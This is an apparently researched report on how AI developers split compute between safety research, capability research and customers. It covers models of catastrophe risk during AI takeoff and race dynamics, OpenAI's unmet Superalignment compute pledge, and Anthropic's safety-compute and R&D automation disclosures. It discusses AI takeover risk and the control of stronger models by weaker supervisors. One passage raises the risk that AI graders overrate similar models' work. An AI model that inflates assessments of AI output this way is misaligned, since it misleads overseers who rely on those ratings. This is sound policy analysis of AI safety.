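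The answer also depends on how large a budget the regulator wants. Each further percentage point taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks, while the harm from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way. Once the service budget exceeds about 30 percent, capability research should contribute even if customers could later use every chip it frees. The same holds at the 11.5 percent budget if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, because losing one point from so large a share hardly slows it. Gan concludes that this probably describes Anthropic. According to the company's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and internal use.

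Two assumptions that Gan has not measured can reverse the advice. One is the value of the exponent ε. If ε is below 0.31, a cut in compute barely slows capability research, so the compute should come from research no matter how many of the freed chips customers can use. If ε is above 0.85, the compute should come from customers even if they can't use any of the freed chips.

The other is that the value of customer services grows with the square root of their compute. With a fourth root, extra compute loses its value to customers faster and the threshold rises to 240 percent. No share can exceed 100 percent, so capability research should then always contribute. With an exponent of 3/4, the threshold falls to 43 percent, and the burden should fall on customers in both of the table's cases. Short-run data on how buyers respond to the price of language models suggest that value falls off even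 faster than with the fourth root. An exponent of 0.1, roughly in line with those data, would put the threshold at almost 60,000 percent. Gan points out that buyers may respond more strongly to prices over longer periods, but the available evidence favors slowing research over rationing customers. His main result, that the burden should fall on customers if they can use the freed chips, depends on a square root that he describes as a choice, not an estimate.

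The threshold barely changes with the length of the takeoff period, staying between about 60 and 64 percent whether takeoff lasts 9, 18 or 36 months. It doesn't change at all with the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed.

### Why the extra safety compute should come early

Changing the shares over time can reduce the danger further without leaving customers worse off. In the best plan with one change of shares, safety research gets 25.8 percent of the compute and customers get 24.2 percent until capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint. After that, both return to their normal shares. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52 percent, compared with 58 percent under constant shares. In a plan with twelve stages, safety research starts with more than a third of the compute and drops to 5 percent by the halfway point. This lowers the probability to 51 percent,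 which is Gan's main result.

Early safety research is valuable because what researchers learn reduces all later danger. Customers also lose little from it at that stage, when the fleet is small and the models are at their weakest. Discounting later losses favors waiting, but at 3 percent a year it has little effect. As long as the regulator is free to adjust both shares, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month.

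When full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the plan removes about half of *H*, the total hazard over the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so halving *H* removes more percentage points when the risk starts out high. A developer that estimates a 10 percent risk at full speed would expect such a plan to lower it to about 5 percent.

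At this budget, the choice between customers and capability research matters much less than the timing. Allowing the twelve-stage plan to cut research as well gains at most 0.9 percentage points. With a budget six times as large, the same change gains 9 points if customers can use the freed chips and almost 16 if they can't.

"Early" here refers to capability, not the calendar. Under the model's formula for arrival dates, the first 30 percent of the capability climb takes about 12 of the 18 months, and the first half takes about 15. The developer would therefore spend heavily on safety for most of the takeoff period and return to 5 percent for roughly the last three months, when three quarters of the danger at full speed arises. This schedule makes sense if safety work produces knowledge that keeps its value, as Gan assumes, but it would be reckless for monitoring, which protects a developer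 only while it is running and matters most when the models are strongest.

The advice also depends on safety research getting no easier as AI improves. Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive by the end but, in the main scenario, don't make safety research any more productive. Gan also tests a threefold rise in safety research productivity, which isn't enough to make later safety spending the better choice. The rise would have to be larger, and fast enough to outweigh the danger that builds up while the developer waits. If AI agents helped alignment researchers as much as they help capability researchers, the rise would be tenfold and the advice might change. Carlsmith's case for holding back during a "sweet spot", when AI systems can already do useful safety work, relies on this kind of improvement.

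The model may also make late spending look worse than it is, because how much researchers learn in it depends on their share of the compute and not on how many chips they have. By month 18 the fleet has grown eightfold, but researchers with 5 percent of it learn no more per month than they did with 5 percent at the start. If learning grew with the square root of the number of chips instead, the growth of the fleet would no longer favor early spending. Some of the reason to spend early would remain, because the danger still ahead would shrink over time as before.

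### When safety work speeds up capability

Everything so far assumes that safety research does not advance capability. Gan also tries versions in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. If the compute for extra safety research comes from serving customers, the developer now reaches each capability level a little sooner. If it comes from capability research, slowing down becomes harder, because each point moved to safety cuts the effective research effort by only 0.8 points.

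With this much spillover, the direct harm is small. A constant split with 14.5 percent for safety gives a 58.7 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 58.1 percent without spillover. The larger effect is on the budget. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of the compute they lost, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could take more of their compute for safety. With constant shares, that would lower the probability of catastrophe by another 5.4 percentage points.

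This result is odd for anyone who worries about fast AI progress. It arises because Gan counts faster progress as a benefit to customers, and the only downside in his model is that safety researchers have less time. The model has a single developer, so no rivals can copy a useful method. Spillover would do more harm if it were large or reached rivals, and Gan doesn't test either case.

He tests how well a regulator does if it must fix the shares without knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, in which researchers may learn more slowly than he assumed or their knowledge may apply poorly to stronger models. In the ten without spillover, the regulator's choice at the 11.5 percent budget comes within 0.15 points of the best constant split it could have chosen with full knowledge. In the cases with spillover, it falls short by up to 5.9 points. This regulator would therefore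 gain more from learning whether safety work has spillover than from learning whether safety research is weak.

A nearly optimal split can still leave very high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario and everything else is the same, full speed ends in catastrophe 97.9 percent of the time, and the regulator's split only lowers this to 96.8 percent.

### What the results rest on

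Gan says the probabilities follow from one scenario's judgments and are not estimates. The threshold hardly moves when he varies how much of the danger is state risk and how late it comes. But the level of risk changes with the judgment about the 12-month pause. If the pause would lower the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, the best twelve-stage plan leaves it at 58 percent instead of 51.

The model assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that outperforms top experts and remains under control can help align its successors. If state risk instead continued from its final level and fell only as knowledge grew, the regulator's constant split would leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, though the advice about who should bear the burden would barely change.

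The model has no separate place for monitoring or evaluation, and restraint appears only as a smaller share of compute for capability research. It assumes the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute, knows what level of capability the developer has reached and can enforce any split, all at no cost. In practice someone would have to pay for each of these, so Gan's results can't help a developer divide its compute between alignment research and restraint tools. Counting evaluation as safety research would mean assuming that test results by themselves make later models safer.

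The model also has no prices. Gan measures customers' losses with an index of services and assumes the fleet grows on schedule regardless of what customers receive. This is defensible over a year or two, because developers buy most of their compute well in advance. But a company that took away a fifth of its customers' compute might find it harder to finance its next fleet, which would leave it with less compute for safety too.

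The paper is a preprint. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra under Gan's direction, wrote the code for the calibration and simulations, and edited the draft. Gan writes that he checked all the output and that separate numerical methods closely reproduced his results. This is good evidence against calculation errors, but it doesn't show that the hazards are realistic. Readers can check some of the results by hand. For instance, if customers' share of the compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, 1 − √(35.2/45) gives the 11.5 percent loss of services to within rounding.

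### How much to spend in total

Gan set the service budget at 11.5 percent as a matter of policy, so a regulator can't use his results to decide how large the sacrifice should be. Jones (2025) addresses that question for a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger comes within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

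In Jones's full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even when he gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying he cannot say exactly what the right number is.

For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than 40 times the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Money on that scale could pay for safety research without taking chips from either of Gan's two sources, if it led to more chips being made. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. In the short run, a large public fund would mostly bid for existing chips, and many of the chips it bought would otherwise have gone to developers.

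Jones's earlier models of economic growth also suggest different timing. In them, people value additional consumption less as they get richer, so a growing economy moves resources toward safety over time. Gan gives customer services the same weight at every date, however plentiful they have become, which is one reason his regulator moves compute away from safety instead.

### What changes when developers have rivals

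In Gan's main scenario, the regulator never delays any level of capability by more than 5.5 months, well short of the 12 months that the deadline allows. The imaginary rival therefore does not affect the advice. In models of AI races, by contrast, rivals are the main reason for spending too little on safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers the simplest model. Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

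Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e* times the level of safety. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

safety = μ/(*en*),

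or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and disaster has a 50 percent chance. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. An agreement that makes developers care less about who wins could therefore achieve more than a safety budget for any one of them.

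*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the budget question because each firm in its model divides limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of the same total resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

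The firms in this model have no customers, so they can increase safety only by going slower. Gan's developer can use its customers' compute for safety without falling behind. This makes customers an attractive source of compute for a company that fears a rival, even where Gan's threshold favors slowing research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to more safety and less speed, because its rivals then slow down too. The experiment on falling behind in a simulated race offers some weak support for this, because players also based their choices on what the opponent had just done.

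In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms that still expect to gain from AGI put some of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts chips could therefore raise the risk when there are few developers and lower it when there are many. Gan takes the fleet as given, so his regulator doesn't decide whether to limit compute.

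Race models also disagree on whether mergers would make AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend fewer teams in most cases, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of Bueno de Mesquita's coauthors, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Merging two of five developers may therefore help or hurt, depending on what they know about each other and how much they can gain by cutting corners.

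More safety research might not end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can each advance at any speed up to a maximum, while the safe level of capability rises over time. The firms may pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. They may also both race at full speed, since neither would gain by slowing down alone. For one form of the danger, Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. A developer could therefore follow Gan's advice and still be in such a race. In his own paper on competing developers, Gan divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others and the contest for first place, and a larger safety share at one company doesn't remove that contest.

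The models conflict most sharply over what developers should know about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's skill and 67 percent when everyone does, because a leader that can see a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep pacing themselves. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and have no agreement to keep, so they use information about each other only to judge how much safety they need to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, and a firm that can't see whether its rival has paused has less reason to pause itself. On this reasoning, publishing each developer's progress is safer when the developers have already agreed to slow down together.

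## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to aligning superintelligence. It had no regulator like Gan's, which can set a developer's safety share and enforce it at no cost. OpenAI chose the amount itself, and its executives decided each quarter how much of the promised compute to provide. Ten months after the promise, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to lead the work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to a fifth.

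### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They were to lead a new team, Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of alignment in four years. Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

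The usual way of aligning models depends on people judging what the models do, but people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. Leike and Sutskever's team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems step by step. This is close to what Carlsmith calls an alignment MVP. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help grade tasks that people find hard to grade, search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

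The post states the promise twice, in slightly different words. In the opening summary, after introducing the new team, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the same compute would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and other risks.

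OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, and the new team was only the main group doing that work. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by that day, regardless of what it acquired later. Reporters and commentators soon blurred both points. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept the limit, describing a fifth of "today's secured computing power", but the South China Morning Post described a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a lot more. Shapira's opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, said the company was giving 20 percent of its compute resources to the team itself. Even Leike left out the limit when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

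The word "secured" is also unclear. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or include capacity it had contracted to receive over the following years.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI divides its compute in a budget that it reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request extra "flex" compute for new projects. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's regular budget was far below a fifth and that leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

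A refused request is weak evidence of neglect by itself, because every group in a company short of chips asks for more than it gets. These refusals are stronger evidence because OpenAI had publicly announced an amount and, according to the sources, the team received far less.

One source said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a schedule such as 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Kahn's article contains no estimate of what the team received.

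Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Altman returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. One source, however, said the problems had been there from the start.

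This disagreement matters to anyone designing a similar pledge. If the trouble started in November, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing with the chief executive. But OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge if the trouble started in July. Both could be true if there was an early shortage that got worse once he was gone.

The team did produce relevant research with the compute it had. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, who may one day have to control systems smarter than they are, so researchers can study the problem before such systems exist. The experiments belong to the part of the team's plan called generalization, which concerns how a model trained on tasks people can supervise will behave on tasks they can't. A source told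 Kahn, though, that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and nobody knows what those would have yielded.

### The team's end

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

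Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described their planned approach to safety. As Kahn summarized it, they would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. That is roughly a move from alignment research towards restraint tools. This could be sensible, but OpenAI had promised the compute for making future, more powerful models safe.

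Other safety researchers left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Still, a research program can do little with compute if the people who know how to use it have left, and OpenAI's pledge didn't include a number of staff.

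### How strong the evidence is

Leike is the best witness, since he co-led the team and spoke under his own name. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. But in the posts Kahn quotes, Leike gives no figures and doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent pledge. The evidence for that accusation comes from the unnamed sources.

The sources had good reason to stay unnamed. Some feared for their jobs and some for their equity, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested shares from anyone who criticized the company. Half a dozen people giving much the same account is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence of how large the shortfall was. The sources all knew the team's side of the story, some may have been repeating each other, and Kahn cites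 no budget documents.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since exposed some of the company's internal conflicts. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But OpenAI's lawyers were disputing claims that it had promised to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't clear the company of breaking its promise about compute.

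### How much compute a fifth could be

How much compute OpenAI promised depends heavily on how the pledge is read. The table illustrates this with round numbers, giving the promised compute as a percentage of each year's total. It assumes that OpenAI has 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge, that this is also what it had "secured to date", and that its total then triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units.

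| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 20 units, 17 of them in year 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 800 |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous. If OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and run them for four years, it would provide 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it meant a fifth of the work those chips could do in one year, it would provide 20 units in total. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether the pledge refers to chips or chip-hours.

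The words "secured to date" don't fit the usual reading of "20 percent of compute" as a fifth of each year's total. That would also have been a very large commitment. On the Epoch AI figures given earlier, a fifth of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 was about $1.4 billion, or 28 percent of its spending on research compute if none of it came from the compute used to serve customers.

Epoch AI estimates that the actual fleet grew about fourfold a year, faster than the one in the example. At that rate, 5 units a year would fall to 0.3 percent of the total by the third year.

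It is harder than it seems to show that OpenAI broke its pledge. The team lasted a little over ten months of the four years. If OpenAI was spreading the 20 percent evenly over that period, it owed the team about 4 percent by then. Had the team received exactly that much, OpenAI would have been on schedule, and team members could still have truthfully said that they never got close to 20 percent. Kahn's sources said the team received far less than a fifth, which could mean 4 percent or almost nothing.

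The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise. Because its compute has grown, doing so late would take only a small share of it. In the example, OpenAI could deliver all 20 units in the last year with about 0.7 percent of that year's compute.

One argument for delivering most of the compute late is that the team's plan needed "vast amounts" only once there was an automated researcher to run. But the team had to build that researcher first, within the same four years, and it said it lacked the compute for its bigger ideas. If OpenAI had such a schedule in mind, it could have told the team, though according to the source it never did.

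### What OpenAI said later

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its pledge. OpenAI replied that it had pledged to devote at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It wrote that it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company, not one team, and that it was upholding the commitment. At about the same time, Altman posted that safety work "across the entire company" would get at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* includes the post but misstates this minimum as "up to 20%".

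Critics accused OpenAI of changing its promise, because nearly everyone had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. OpenAI has the stronger case on this point, because its 2023 post did say that many teams would contribute, although the opening summary gave a different impression.

Altman's use of the word "safety" is a bigger problem for OpenAI. In 2023 it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the safety of its current models as separate, additional work. If the 20 percent now covers all safety efforts, OpenAI can count compute it would have used anyway, for instance to test its next product or to catch customers who misuse the current one. Altman's post also leaves out that the pledge applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured, and that it was to be used over four years. Someone who read only his post would expect much more compute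 than OpenAI had promised, while the wider definition lets OpenAI provide the original amount with much less alignment research.

In the example, OpenAI has 4,000 units over the four years, so 20 units are 0.5 percent of the total. A company that gave half a percent of its compute to anything it called safety would therefore keep the pledge in full. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. OpenAI could easily be keeping its commitment, as it says, but outsiders can't tell because it gave no figures in its reply to the senators or in Altman's post.

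OpenAI could hardly defend itself by arguing that the compute had better uses, because it had justified the pledge by writing that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. If it had changed its mind about that, it could have said so. Some people would still defend OpenAI on those grounds. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the safety community's fears overhyped and AGI still decades away. If they were right, giving chips to the Superalignment team meant forgoing valuable uses elsewhere.

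### What the team would have needed

OpenAI's standard for the team's success included producing evidence that convinced other researchers the problem was solved. The company set no comparable standard for its compute pledge, and the team had no way to hold the company to it.

Most basically, the pledge lacked a figure for the compute OpenAI had "secured to date." The team could add up the chip-hours it had used, but it couldn't calculate its share without knowing the total. A promise in chip-hours, with a date for each part, would have served the team better. Spread evenly, the example's 20 units come to 1.25 per quarter, so the team should have received 3.75 by the end of March 2024. If it had logged only 1 unit by then, it could have asked for the missing 2.75 at the next budget meeting. Instead, it had to ask for flex compute as a favor.

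As the table shows, a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the fleet grows. A developer could promise a fixed number of chip-hours or a share of its current research compute, whichever is larger. The team could check the fixed amount against its own records, but checking the share would require someone to confirm the developer's total research compute. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log the chip-hours of every workload, which would give auditors such a total.

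OpenAI also had legitimate reasons not to hand over all the pledged compute at once. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or about 800 for each of the team's 25 or so members, and a new group may struggle to use so many chips well. A schedule that starts low and rises would deal with this if the company writes down the later amounts in advance and lets the team carry over what it can't yet use. The company should also specify the kind of compute, because an experiment that needs thousands of linked chips for a week can't run on scattered machines that other jobs leave free for an hour.

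It also matters who can refuse the alignment team's requests for compute. McGrew was in charge of research generally, so he presumably had other projects that needed the same chips. A better arrangement would let the head of the alignment team use the promised compute without permission, and require any executive who wanted to withhold some of it to explain why to the board in writing. Sutskever had some of this power while he was a director, but he held it personally, so the team lost it when it lost him.

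A team that sees a shortfall also needs to be free to talk about it. The people best placed to check OpenAI's pledge risked losing their jobs or their equity if they spoke. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause that threatened people's equity, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. As long as such terms apply, a team could find its budget short every quarter and the public would hear nothing until people started to resign. Employees could report a shortfall without revealing research secrets, since saying that they received 1 unit of the 3.75 they were due gives away very little.

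### Later promises

Altman made another ambitious promise on September 12, 2026, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

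The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of employee-level access, but otherwise welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The blogger takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. In both cases, OpenAI has ended up describing its commitment in terms easier to meet than those people first heard.

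The new agreements are much easier to check, though. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI will provide the compute for Apollo's tests. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. By the middle of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the reports have appeared. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they won't show how OpenAI divides its compute.

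Other developers have made few commitments comparable to the 2023 pledge. Anthropic's 6 percent is an estimate of what it did in one week, and it made no promise about later weeks. OpenAI now describes safety commitments in terms other than a share of compute. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, and a rule that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. Some outsiders still favor a fixed share. The pseudonymous ptd (2026) argues in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that developers should promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach a stated score on a capability index. With a trigger of this kind, the Superalignment team would at least have known when its compute was due.

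## What developers report about their compute and staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't calculate its share of the compute because nobody gave it the total. Anthropic's disclosure of September 17, 2026, gives two safety shares and states the total for each. In the week of July 13 to 20, the company estimated, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development and about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research and development. Soni described the disclosure as one of the most detailed public views of how leading developers work. It covers only one company, and its compute figures cover only one week.

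### Two shares of two totals

The 6 percent is safety work's share of a total that excludes the chips serving customers. If research used between half and three quarters of all Anthropic's chips, safety work used between 3 and 4.5 percent of them.

The 12 percent is a share of a smaller total, the compute used for research that AI systems carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes it as the part of agent-led research compute that went to safety projects. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Soni describe it the same way. EconoTimes instead reported that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all research compute, and its article doesn't say how much of the agents' compute went to safety.

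Together, the two shares limit how much of the research compute AI-driven work can have used. If *q* is that fraction and *r* is the safety share of the remaining research compute, then

0.12*q* + *r*(1 − *q*) = 0.06.

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be much more than a half. If agents used a quarter of the research compute, the safety share of the rest was 4 percent.

Anthropic may steer its agents towards safety, but the gap could also come from what falls into each total. Large training runs use many chips, and if Anthropic doesn't class them as AI-driven, they lower the overall safety share without changing the agents' share. Removing a run that takes 20 percent of research compute would raise the safety share of what remains from 6 to 7.5 percent. Training runs would have to take half the research compute for their removal to raise it to 12 percent, so they probably explain only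 part of the gap.

A single week is also a short measurement period. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a developer's 100 research chips, and a training run that uses 30 of the others ends. If the developer then uses those 30 chips to serve customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6 to 8.6 percent, although the safety teams have gained no chips. Figures for a whole year would smooth out most such swings and make it harder for a developer to pick a week when its safety share looks high.

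### What Anthropic counted as safety

According to Infobae, safety work included alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. The 6 percent combines alignment research with some restraint tools. If Anthropic moved half of its evaluation compute to alignment research, the reported share would stay the same, so the figure doesn't show how Anthropic divides its safety compute between the two.

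When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which is why it calls its figures conservative (Soni). If such work took 10 percent of research compute, counting it as safety work would have raised the reported safety share from 6 percent to 16 percent.

When it is unclear whether work counts as safety or capability research, there is good reason to count it as capability research. A company that wants to look careful will be tempted to describe capability work as safety work, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that regulators or companies could use to limit capability research. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they want the definition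 to hold up when companies reframe projects to avoid the label. They don't worry much about activities that use little compute, because misclassifying them hardly changes the total.

Anthropic's rule is still looser than Dean and Larsen's. A project that helps safety a lot and capability somewhat less would count as safety under Anthropic's rule but as capability under Dean and Larsen's. Dean and Larsen's rule would therefore probably give a share below 6 percent.

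Dean and Larsen's proposal includes a hypothetical disclosure that shows how a company could truthfully publish three different figures for safety's share of its compute. In the example, 64 percent of all compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research such as safety, and 4 percent to classifiers that screen for misuse. Safety research gets 4 percent of all compute, or 6 percent of research compute. If the classifiers count as safety, the share is 8 percent of all compute.

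### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude performs. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Business Today).

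Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that AI did at least what the company calls "large chunks of work under close human direction" on more than 90 percent of the work, including the part it led. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months may overstate the underlying change. A task counts toward this figure only once Claude can do most of it from one prompt, so tasks where Claude does large parts under close direction are left out. Many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February, and a moderate improvement in the model could have moved them all above it. The figure also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if they were the quick ones.

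Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today. A model might overrate the contribution of a similar model, or a new version might grade more generously than the last, which would look like a rise in automation. Anthropic thinks any leading developer could produce the same index from its own data and have a third party validate it (Engadget). Human graders outside the company could start by rating a sample of the same tasks.

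The count of about 30,000 agents leaves out those that don't run on the company's main internal platform. The agents on the platform made more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly 45 an hour each. A decision could be anything from opening a file to launching an expensive experiment, so nobody can convert that total into a number of human researchers.

Anthropic has not published the share of its AI labor that goes to safety, which would be the most useful number for deciding how to divide that labor. The closest figure it has published is the 12 percent, which is a share of compute. If every agent used the same amount of compute, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been doing safety work at any given time. But an agent that reads transcripts all day uses much less compute than one that trains experimental models.

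### What the accounts for investors add

The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document American companies submit to the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Gan quotes a passage in which the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", from which it supplies its customers, its own internal needs and the teams that study and build its models. The company also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Chips for safety work therefore usually have to come from some other use, and if the pool is as flexible as Anthropic tells investors, the company can mostly choose how large a share safety gets.

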